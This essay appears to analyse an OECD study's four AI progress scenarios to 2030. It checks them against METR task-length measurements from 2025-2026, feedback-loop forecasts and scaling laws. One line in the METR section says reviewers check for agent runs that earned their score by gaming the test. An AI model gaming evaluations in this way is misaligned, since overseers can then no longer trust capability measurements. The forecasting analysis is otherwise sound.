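The OECD paper compares its Progress Continues scenario to Moore's law, under which computer chips doubled in power roughly every two years for five decades. Moore's law is a good precedent for an exponential trend that outlasts repeated predictions of its end. Engineers kept the doubling going by finding a new technique whenever an old one reached its limits, much as AI developers added reasoning training when doubts spread about larger models.

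But the doubling became harder to sustain. The study cites work by Nicholas Bloom and other economists on the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and they estimated that the doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI progress relies even more on growing effort. The compute used to train frontier systems has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, or grown about a thousandfold every five years. Chips improving at the pace of Moore's law would have provided less than a sixfold increase over five years, and developers made up much of the difference by buying more chips. Spending cannot grow at that rate for fifty years, but the Progress Continues scenario requires that growth only until 2030.

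Moore's law also describes something engineers can count, the number of transistors on a chip, but AI ability has no comparable unit. A thousandfold increase in compute could improve it dramatically or only modestly. The comparison therefore supports continued growth in inputs such as compute better than it supports continued growth in AI ability.

### Progress Accelerates

In this scenario, AI systems match people at most or all mental work by 2030. They can do almost any professional task on a computer, however long or complicated. In Progress Continues, a person sets the objective, but here the systems work towards broad strategic goals with about as much autonomy as a human. They reconsider those goals when circumstances change and call on people when necessary.

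In this scenario, breakthroughs in storing and retrieving information give AI systems full continual learning, so their skills keep improving after release. They produce original creative work intentionally and manage complex relationships with many people. Robots handle complex tasks in many industries, but are mostly still worse than human workers at jobs they weren't specifically developed for.

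Hobbs and colleagues attribute the acceleration to a combination of continued exponential gains from existing methods, new research breakthroughs, and increasing contributions from AI coding assistants to AI development. The last of these is the main addition to the causes behind the Progress Continues scenario. They do not estimate how much each cause would contribute.

In Progress Accelerates, seven indicators reach level 5 and the two physical ones reach level 4. Social interaction, problem solving and metacognition each rise three levels in about five years. Social interaction also differs most between the two scenarios, at level 3 in Progress Continues and level 5 in Progress Accelerates, while every other indicator differs by one level.

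The OECD's case for this scenario starts with the better algorithms that AI systems had already found by 2025 for running data centres, designing chips and training AI. Later systems might discover new algorithms by themselves or help researchers test ideas faster. AI also produces material for training AI to reason, which could eventually lead to broad reasoning ability.

They spend longer on the case against it. Learning continually and generalising from little data may require ideas that nobody has had yet. AI systems often struggle with problems unlike those in their training data, which would limit their use in making discoveries. Faster programming would also help little if researchers were waiting for chips or electricity to run their experiments.

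The authors also cite an outdated result from a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by about 20%. A newer study by METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, found speed-ups of 4–20%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). METR thought those figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

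### DNA sequencing as a precedent

The precedent for the Progress Accelerates scenario is DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020. Hobbs and colleagues say its cost efficiency improved super-exponentially, meaning the rate of improvement itself increased. They attribute this to new sequencing methods.

The cost of sequencing a human genome fits that description only in part, because it fell sharply once, between two periods of slower decline, instead of falling ever faster. It was about $100 million in 2001 and about $10 million in 2007. Laboratories then switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once, and by 2012 the cost had dropped below $10,000. By 2020 it had fallen only about another tenfold.

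The history of sequencing suggests that a new method can suddenly speed up a field, and that the burst can end within a few years. Reasoning training may have sped up AI in the same way. This history provides no evidence about AI speeding up its own development, because sequencing machines did not design their successors. The Progress Accelerates scenario also requires AI to do things it has never done, whereas cheaper sequencing does the same job for less money.

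### The variants

The table shows how the four variants differ from the scenarios they modify.

| Ability | Continues | Forgetful AI | Digital-Only AI | Accelerates | AGI | Super-intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | >5 |
| Social interaction | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | >5 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | >5 |
| Creativity | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | >5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | >5 |
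| Knowledge, learning and memory | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | >5 |
| Vision | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | >5 |
| Physical manipulation | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Robotic intelligence | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Forgetful AI can do multi-step tasks and produce useful creative work, but it tends to fail when it has to retain something that was not in its training data. Its databases and long texts do not help enough, because it cannot efficiently find what matters in them. Poor memory also lowers it by one level in both social interaction and problem solving. It is socially weaker than the AI in Progress Slows, even though its own scenario has faster progress.

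In Digital-Only AI, robots stay near their 2025 level, and vision also lags because cluttered real-world places remain hard to interpret. This variant requires only that the existing gap between software and robotics widen.

The authors define artificial general intelligence (AGI) here as at least human ability on every indicator. This AGI variant differs from the main Progress Accelerates scenario by one level on each of the two physical scales. Many definitions of AGI leave robots out. For example, *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. Progress Accelerates comes close to meeting that definition without any further progress in robotics, so a company that predicts AGI may mean the main scenario rather than the variant.

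Superintelligence surpasses people on the seven non-physical scales. The authors reason that developers could give AI systems far more computation, data and memory than a human brain has, though the systems would probably have to use these resources much more efficiently than today's do.

AI that only did human work faster or more accurately would be hard to distinguish from the AI in the Progress Accelerates scenario, which already outclasses experts at almost all forms of reasoning and finishes tasks much sooner than people. The clear difference is the ability to do entirely new kinds of intellectual work, but the study gives no example of such work.

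### Following the trend

People who expect fast progress by 2030 do so for different reasons. Some simply extend existing trends, which require no new mechanism.

Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, is the fullest statement of this view. It mainly argues that extrapolation has worked well for a decade, so anyone who predicts a break in the trend needs a good reason. Epoch AI examines six possible reasons: models could stop improving with scale, data could run short, electricity could run short, investors could withdraw, developers could shift their efforts to better algorithms, or they could shift them to running models instead of training them.

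Epoch AI finds none of the six compelling. It estimates that public human-written text will last until at least 2027, that synthetic data can supplement it, and that electricity is unlikely to limit training before 2028. A shift to better algorithms would probably encourage developers to use more compute, because each unit would achieve more. Epoch AI also sees no particular reason for algorithmic progress to speed up, so its forecast does not rely on AI improving itself.

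The forecast is fairly modest for such steep trends. By 2030, AI would write complex scientific software from a plain description, help mathematicians turn sketched proofs into formal ones, and answer difficult questions about laboratory procedures. Researchers in many sciences would have assistants like the coding assistants of 2025. These new assistants would eventually raise productivity on the relevant tasks by 10–20%.

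The forecast already looks too cautious in mathematics, because the OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture in May 2026 did more than formalise a mathematician's sketch. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, forecast how long a software task AI agents would be able to complete by December. She extended the existing trend and added a margin in case it was speeding up, but by early March she considered her forecast far too low.

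Cotra also argues that month-long projects may not be much harder for AI than week-long ones. One person has to debug a program in one go because each step depends on the last, but a project that takes months usually consists of pieces that different people can do, and it may even benefit from being divided. If AI agents could reliably finish two-week tasks, some could act as managers and assign the pieces to others, who would keep careful notes. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But AI agents are cheap and patient, so they could do much more planning and documentation than a human team would tolerate.

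The heads of leading laboratories draw bolder conclusions from the same kind of reasoning. 80,000 Hours quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as arguing in January 2026 that AI would surpass people at essentially everything within a few years "if the exponential continues". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in June 2026 that AGI was only a few years away; in late 2024 he had suggested a decade. Both men run companies that benefit from such expectations, and the article's author considers the laboratory heads too optimistic. Amodei assumes only a steady exponential and arrives at something like Progress Accelerates, while Hobbs and colleagues extend existing trends and arrive at Progress Continues, so the conclusion depends largely on which trend one extends and how steep it is.

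That choice became harder in November 2026, when OpenAI published a record of its pretraining since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that later methods mainly harness it. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity figures. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

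Four more years at the old rate would lower the figure by about 0.09, and four at the new rate by about 0.62. The new rate is based on less than a year of one company's models, and the test text comes entirely from OpenAI's own code. The decline also can't continue indefinitely, because text is partly unpredictable. Even so, the figures are evidence against the claim in both slower scenarios that gains from pretraining have begun to run out. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that Pachocki also warned that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027, a possibility that goes beyond extending the current trend.

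### Expecting a feedback loop

The other group expects AI to speed up AI research, producing better AI that would speed up the research further. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) made this view widely known through a detailed story of the coming years. The authors later clarified that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

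The AI Futures Project divides future AI progress into milestones. A leading AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The last milestone is AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which roughly corresponds to the row of 5s in the Progress Accelerates scenario.

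The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* models the first step simply, starting with how much AI speeds up programmers and assuming that the extra speed beyond their normal pace doubles at regular intervals. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. On these estimates, the extra speed has to rise from 1 to 19 times the normal pace, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

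The predicted date depends heavily on the starting speedup. If AI made programmers only 4% faster, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the extra speed would have to double almost nine times, and the date would move to spring 2030. The group's full model adds the feedback itself and the time developers need to retrain a model before they benefit from a new algorithm. An earlier version, which relied on task length, was even less stable. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) showed that changing one assumption could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

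METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the historical rate, mostly because of AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in November that AI was already accelerating its own development, and their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Even in their most aggressive August forecast, they had put the chance of this much acceleration by November below 4%.

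Lifland and colleagues reach a similar date without further acceleration, by extending the recent pace in a straight line. At that pace, extending the trend and modeling the feedback loop give almost the same forecast. But the estimate behind it is uncertain. It falls from 2 to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

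Anthropic came close to endorsing the claim, writing in the documents for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that threshold as twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expect very fast progress, while many others remain sceptical.

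In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), members of the two groups disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind describes the strongest version of the loop, in which AI systems keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data until they make perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He gives this a 10–20% chance within three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Kokotajlo expects today's weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear quickly once AI does the research.

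Erdil doubts the loop but still expects that, by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any game on the video-game store Steam and robots will fold laundry at about human speed.

The weakest part of the case for Progress Accelerates is the inference from AI research to other fields. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that faster research at Anthropic is evidence only that AI can automate AI research. To surpass experts in other fields, AI systems may need data collected in those fields, and even a brilliant automated researcher could have to wait for it. AI might then outperform every human AI researcher and still be mediocre at negotiation or teaching. The OECD study has no variant for that outcome, because both variants of Progress Accelerates only add abilities.

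## How the study turns task length into four curves, and where 2026 falls

People who extend the trend and people who expect a feedback loop both rely heavily on the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. Hobbs and colleagues use it in an annex to draw a curve to mid-2030 for each of their four scenarios. The curves only supplement the scenarios, but they are the study's most precise claims about the pace of progress, so they are the easiest part to compare with what has happened since.

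### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because benchmark scores are a poor guide to what a system can do in practice. They rated tasks by how long people take to complete them, then looked for the length at which AI systems begin to fail.

Their organisation, METR, has continued the measurements, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person needs an hour and another four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable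 timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while testing the task.

An AI agent then attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts automatically, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent earned the score by gaming the test. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

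P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives 80% success.

For GPT-5, METR's original estimate of h was 137 minutes, and the study puts the 80% horizon at 26 minutes. Those two points imply a k of about 0.83. The curve predicts that GPT-5 would succeed 20% of the time on tasks of about 12 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more very short tasks to do so.

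GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about two hours, but its chance of success varies widely between tasks of about that length. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person.

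The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, so their times resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer. A programmer who already knew the code would often be faster. METR therefore warns against taking an eight-hour horizon to mean that AI can do a full day of a professional's work. People often overlook this warning. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes engineers and businesspeople passing the graph around as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce.

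In the original data, which cover models from 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a particular date, but this exponential curve fitted much better than either.

### Four curves from one starting point

Hobbs and colleagues begin the software curves at GPT-5's 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. The annex gives no starting month, but the results fit a start at the beginning of November 2025, just after the study's evidence cutoff. Each scenario then has its own rule:

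- In Progress Stalls, the horizon doubles once, to 274 minutes or about 4.6 hours, and stays there.
- In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before: 7 months, then 9.1, 11.8, 15.4 and so on.
- In Progress Continues, every doubling takes seven months.
- In Progress Accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before: 7 months, then 6.3, 5.7, 5.1 and so on.

Under the rule for Progress Accelerates, the horizon becomes infinite in September 2031. The doubling times form a geometric series, 7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + ..., whose sum is 7/(1 − 0.9), or 70 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period. A hyperbola, which is the same general kind of curve, fitted METR's early data poorly. That poor fit is only mild evidence against the scenario, because an acceleration caused by AI doing AI research would hardly have shown up in models released before March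 2025.

At t months after the start, the horizon in minutes is 137 × (1 + 0.3t/7)^2.64 in Progress Slows, 137 × 2^(t/7) in Progress Continues, and 137 × (1 − t/70)^−6.58 in Progress Accelerates. The table gives the results in hours of human work.

| Date | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 4.6 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| December 2027 | 4.6 | 16 | 27 | 42 |
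| December 2028 | 4.6 | 28 | 89 | 320 |
| July 2030 | 4.6 | 58 | 585 | about 90,000 |

The last figure, more than forty years of full-time work, does not appear in the study. Hobbs and colleagues stop every curve at about a month because they assume the time horizon is no longer a useful indicator beyond that, and they write ">1 month" for anything longer. Cotra similarly doubts its usefulness for projects of several weeks, because a team can usually divide them up. One of her METR colleagues has suggested rating such projects by the calendar time a large team would need, which may reflect their difficulty better than the hours one person would need.

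After thirteen months, three of the four curves lie within an hour and a half of one another. METR's estimates for the best models have margins of error far wider than that, so no measurement made in 2026 could show which of the three rules is right. The curves separate clearly only around the end of 2028, when the horizon under Progress Continues is three times the horizon under Progress Slows, and the horizon under Progress Accelerates is more than three times the horizon under Progress Continues. Measurements made in 2026 can still test the starting doubling time of seven months, which all three curves share.

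### A month of days and nights

In Progress Continues, task length doubles eight times between November 2025 and July 2030, a 256-fold increase from 137 minutes to 35,072 minutes. Hobbs and colleagues report this as 24 days, which is correct only if each day counts as 24 hours. Their one-month limit of 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, likewise includes every hour of a calendar month.

METR's timings count the hours people spend working. At eight hours a day, 35,072 minutes is 73 working days, or about three and a half months in an ordinary job. The one-month limit, converted the same way, is a little over four working months. The scenario's narrative describes professional projects that would take a person about a month, less than a third of the length the curve gives. A reader who takes "24 days" to mean working days, or about five weeks at the office, will underestimate the curve. It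 passes one working month, about 173 hours, in the middle of 2029, a year before the scenario's date.

However, the annex's graph plots 80% horizons, which start at 26 minutes and reach 111 hours, or just under three working weeks, after eight doublings. The software curve for Progress Continues therefore does not quite reach a working month by mid-2030, although the narrative describes month-long projects. The narrative also describes high reliability, but one failure in five is more than many employers would accept from software they don't intend to supervise.

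The annex also gives two different starting values. The horizon for software engineering is 137 minutes in its table, but in its text GPT-5 can complete tasks of 217 minutes half the time. The larger number looks like a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes. If the Progress Continues curve started from 217 minutes, it would reach every later value four to five months sooner. In January 2026, METR re-estimated GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes on a revised set of tasks, so the 217 minutes in the text is now, by coincidence, closer to METR's figure than the 137 minutes in the table.

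### How much depends on the acceleration rate

Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% in the rule for Progress Accelerates "relatively arbitrary," and it does not come from data. They give alternative dates for the scenario: 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, 2034 if each were 3% faster, and 2037 with no acceleration.

The table compares these dates with the month in which each curve reaches the study's own limit of 43,830 minutes.

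| Each doubling shorter by | Reaches 43,830 minutes | Becomes infinite | Study's date for the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | September 2030 | never | 2037 |
| 3% | March 2030 | 2045 | 2034 |
| 10% | April 2029 | September 2031 | 2030 |
| 30% | September 2027 | October 2027 | 2027 |

The dates for a 43,830-minute task span three years, while the study's dates for Progress Accelerates span ten. Hobbs and colleagues do not state what task length marks the scenario's arrival, but a threshold of about twenty doublings reproduces their dates. Twenty doublings multiply the horizon by roughly a million, from 137 minutes to more than a thousand years of one person's work. If they obtained the dates this way, most of the ten-year spread comes from task lengths at which, by their own account, the measure no longer works.

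At a 30% rate, the curve also goes from month-long tasks to infinite task length in about a month, which is too short for a developer to train and release even one new model. A real acceleration would have to level off, because the doubling time would otherwise soon be shorter than the time needed to do the experiments. The annex has no rule for this leveling off, so its Progress Accelerates curve is best used to illustrate "faster than exponential" growth, and the exact dates deserve little weight.

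The starting doubling time matters as much as the acceleration rate but gets less attention. In August 2025, two months before the study's cutoff, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. At a constant 135 days, the horizon would exceed 14,000 hours, or roughly seven years of work, by July 2030. Hobbs and colleagues preferred the long-run rate, which is defensible because the faster estimates covered only a few models and months. But in the autumn of 2025, "progress continues at its present rate" could refer to either rate, and the two lead to very different futures. The Progress Continues curve uses the slower one.

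### The other six kinds of task

Hobbs and colleagues did the same extrapolation for six other kinds of task, using figures that METR published in 2025. The figures include only 50% horizons. If the usual relationship holds, the 80% horizons would be five to ten times shorter. The last column applies the rule for Progress Continues over the same 56 months as for software.

| Task | 50% horizon in 2025 (minutes) | Doubling time (months) | Continues, July 2030 |
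|---|---|---|---|
| Expert science questions | 741 | 2.5 | over the one-month limit |
| Competition mathematics | 119 | 2.9 | over the one-month limit |
| Autonomous driving | 93 | 20 | 11 hours |
| Web navigation | 2.5 | 5 | 98 hours |
| Using a computer by sight | 1.8 | 4 | 490 hours |
| Handling objects in simulation | 1.8 | 6 | 19 hours |

Driving is the exception. Its horizon doubles fewer than three times by mid-2030 because the figure is based on Tesla's driving software, which has improved much more slowly than chatbots. It is the only one of the seven measurements that comes from machines operating in the physical world. The slower progress fits the study's view that robots lag behind software, though a single product is weak evidence for a whole field.

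Several of the other figures cannot be taken literally. No multiple-choice question takes an expert 12 hours, so the 741 minutes for science presumably comes from extending the fitted curve well past the longest question. The length of computer-use tasks AI can complete would have to grow more than 16,000-fold in under five years, from less than two minutes to three working months. The study acknowledges that these trends rest on less data than the one for software. METR found similar exponential growth across domains but very different levels, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A statement such as "AI can do tasks of eight hours" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the kind of task.

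### When AI passed the Progress Stalls ceiling

The Progress Stalls curve doubles only once more, to 274 minutes. The best available estimate passed that level before the OECD published the study. On 19 December 2025, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to its record with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. A METR researcher explains this figure, given there as "4 hours and 50 minutes", in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

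That estimate alone was not conclusive, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes and the true value could easily have been below the ceiling. In late January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its estimates that put Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729.

The new version also complicates the comparison because it raised the estimate for GPT-5, the study's starting point, from 138 minutes to 214. A ceiling of twice the starting value would then be 428 minutes, a little over seven hours, and Opus 4.5 would be below it. Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and Cotra reports a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That whole interval is above the original 4.6-hour ceiling. The central estimate is also well above the revised ceiling, though the lower end of the interval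 is below it.

By the study's own number, AI passed the Progress Stalls ceiling in December 2025, and the result was statistically secure by February 2026. On the revised scale, the central estimate passed it in February. Either way, software ability had passed the Progress Stalls curve within about two weeks of the study's publication, although the curve doesn't measure the other abilities in that scenario.

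### Late 2026 against the other three curves

The horizon reaches 12 hours in March 2027 in Progress Continues and about a month earlier in Progress Accelerates. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, a year ahead of both. If the curves start from the revised figure for GPT-5, Opus 4.6's lead over Progress Continues shrinks to about nine months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was at the bottom of Cotra's interval, it was roughly on the revised curve.

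Measurement then became difficult. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The best models were already approaching the end of METR's scale when the Progress Continues curve stood at about four hours. That curve does not reach 16 hours until the middle of 2027.

A rough estimate for December 2026 has to start from Opus 4.6 and assume a growth rate for the ten months since. The long-run doubling time of 196 days gives 35 hours. METR's estimate of 131 days for models since 2023 gives about 60 hours, and its estimate of 89 days for models since 2024 gives about 127. The study's curves give 7 to 9 hours for December 2026, or 12 to 14 on the revised scale. Even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, combined with the slowest growth rate, gives more than 15 hours.

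These figures are extrapolations, but they agree with the expectations of Cotra, who is close to the data. In January 2026, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March she was guessing more than 100 hours for the kind of software task METR uses. A 40-hour horizon, one working week, would be towards the low end of these estimates and still almost five times the Progress Continues figure for December. That curve doesn't reach 40 hours until spring 2028.

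METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. It reports that METR found some capabilities still improving exponentially, though models are weaker on tasks that call for judgement. It gives the earlier doubling time as four months, which matches METR's estimate for models since 2023. The original graph, which went back to 2019, showed a doubling time of seven months.

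The evidence from 2026 counts against the seven-month doubling time, fairly strongly for checkable software tasks, but it does not establish that progress is accelerating as in the fourth scenario, Progress Accelerates. A constant doubling time of 131 days would reach the study's one-month limit in late 2028, several months before that scenario's curve, and would stay ahead of the curve until about the end of 2029. Over a year or two, growth with a short, constant doubling time looks much like growth with a shrinking one. Telling them apart requires checking whether doubling times keep getting shorter over several successive periods.

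METR's data hint at this, since the estimated doubling time falls from 196 days for the full record to 131 for models since 2023 and 89 for models since 2024. But the later estimates rely on fewer models, and the change could be a single step up caused by reasoning training. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay that puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, favors the single-step explanation. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of spending on compute. The figures up to February 2026 show no slowdown.

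### How far the measurements can be trusted

The change in METR's set of tasks is one reason for caution. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The revision hardly changed the estimated doubling time for the full period since 2019, but it cut the estimate for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131 (95% interval 107 to 161), because it lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The estimate fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5. METR believes the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The revision, not any change in the models, accounts for about half of the gap between the long-run doubling time of 196 days and the newer 131.

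METR also moved its tests to different software at the same time, but this mattered less. The same models had nearly identical horizons on the new tasks with the old and the new software. In March 2026, METR corrected a separate statistical mistake that had affected its published figures.

The data on human times are weaker, especially for long tasks. The new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Skilled programmers are expensive, and few will spend several days on a test problem. These long tasks largely determine the horizons of the best models, so the horizon estimates for 2026 depend far more on estimated human times than those for 2024 did. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less.

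In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results while treating each human time as uncertain instead of exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 up or down. Counting the attempts in which people failed would raise horizons by 28–47%, because METR's method uses only successful attempts and so makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

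A factor of 2.3 equals only 1.2 doublings, or between five and eight months of progress. It could erase much of the lead that Opus 4.6 had over the Progress Continues curve, but it has little effect on the slope and could not bring AI back to a plateau. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test one other possible bias. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look too short, recent horizons would be too low, and the true doubling time would be even shorter than the published one.

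METR's logistic fit assumes that multiplying the human time a task takes by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI barely increased between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

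Some of the growth since 2023 was therefore easier to achieve. GPT-4 started at under four minutes on the revised scale, so its successors had to pass through this easy range. But that can't explain the more recent pace. Claude Sonnet 3.7, from February 2025, already had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. The horizon doubled every 3.7 months over that period, entirely within the range where Fithian found that longer tasks really are harder.

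Near-saturation affects the newest models most. A logistic curve locates the 50% point well when a model passes many tasks on one side of it and fails many on the other. Of the 19 software tasks that Cotra counts as longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. With so few failures left, a slightly different result on two or three tasks can move the estimate by many hours, which is why the interval extends to 66 hours. Saturation makes the exact level uncertain, but it is also a sign of progress, because it happens only when a model solves most of the tasks.

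Some support comes from outside METR. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same idea to different machine-learning tasks and finds that a single curve fits models from June 2023 to February 2026 very well. A language model estimated the human times, so the result is better evidence for a steady trend than for any particular horizon. The paper also notes that METR let people use AI on some of its research tasks. Such help shortens the human times and makes AI systems' horizons look lower.

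The largest disagreement is about which tasks to measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-style figures with data on work that employees at OpenAI and Google gave to AI. He estimates a current figure on METR's scale by converting scores on a general index of AI capability into time horizons, which gives 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models of September 2026. OpenAI's internal figure is about 12 minutes, 133 times smaller, and Google's is about 9 minutes.

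The Progress Continues curve at 80% success was at about 70 minutes that month. AI's task length was more than twenty times that by Naam's conversion, but only about a sixth of it by OpenAI's internal data. The first comparison relies on a converted figure, 26.7 hours, that goes beyond what METR's tasks could measure. The second compares messy office work with a curve that started from METR's tidy tasks, so it does not show that AI has fallen behind the trend. Naam's point about level is still hard to dismiss. Hobbs and colleagues use the curves to make their scenarios concrete for governments, and a minister who hears "tasks of 24 days" will think of ordinary work, where the starting point in 2025 was probably far below 137 minutes.

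## Whether more computing power, data and money keep paying off

The task-length curves can continue only if developers keep adding compute, data and money, and these additions keep improving their systems. Hobbs and colleagues report that since 2010, developers of frontier systems have increased training data 2.6-fold, parameters 2.4-fold and compute more than fourfold a year. Public evidence on how much this growth improves models is better now than it was at the time of the study, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since published how well their models predict text.

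### What a scaling law predicts

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how researchers score this, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". They give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do the same for every token in a test text, take the natural logarithm of each probability p, and average the n results with the sign reversed:

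loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ) / n

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and his colleagues found that the loss falls as a power law in compute, data and parameters. The software podcast CoRecursive presents this result as the reason that adding more chips worked so well. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a version with a floor:

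L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The floor of 1.69 represents the part of text that no model can predict. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so ten times the parameters and ten times the data require a hundred times the compute.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Relative compute | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
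| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 |
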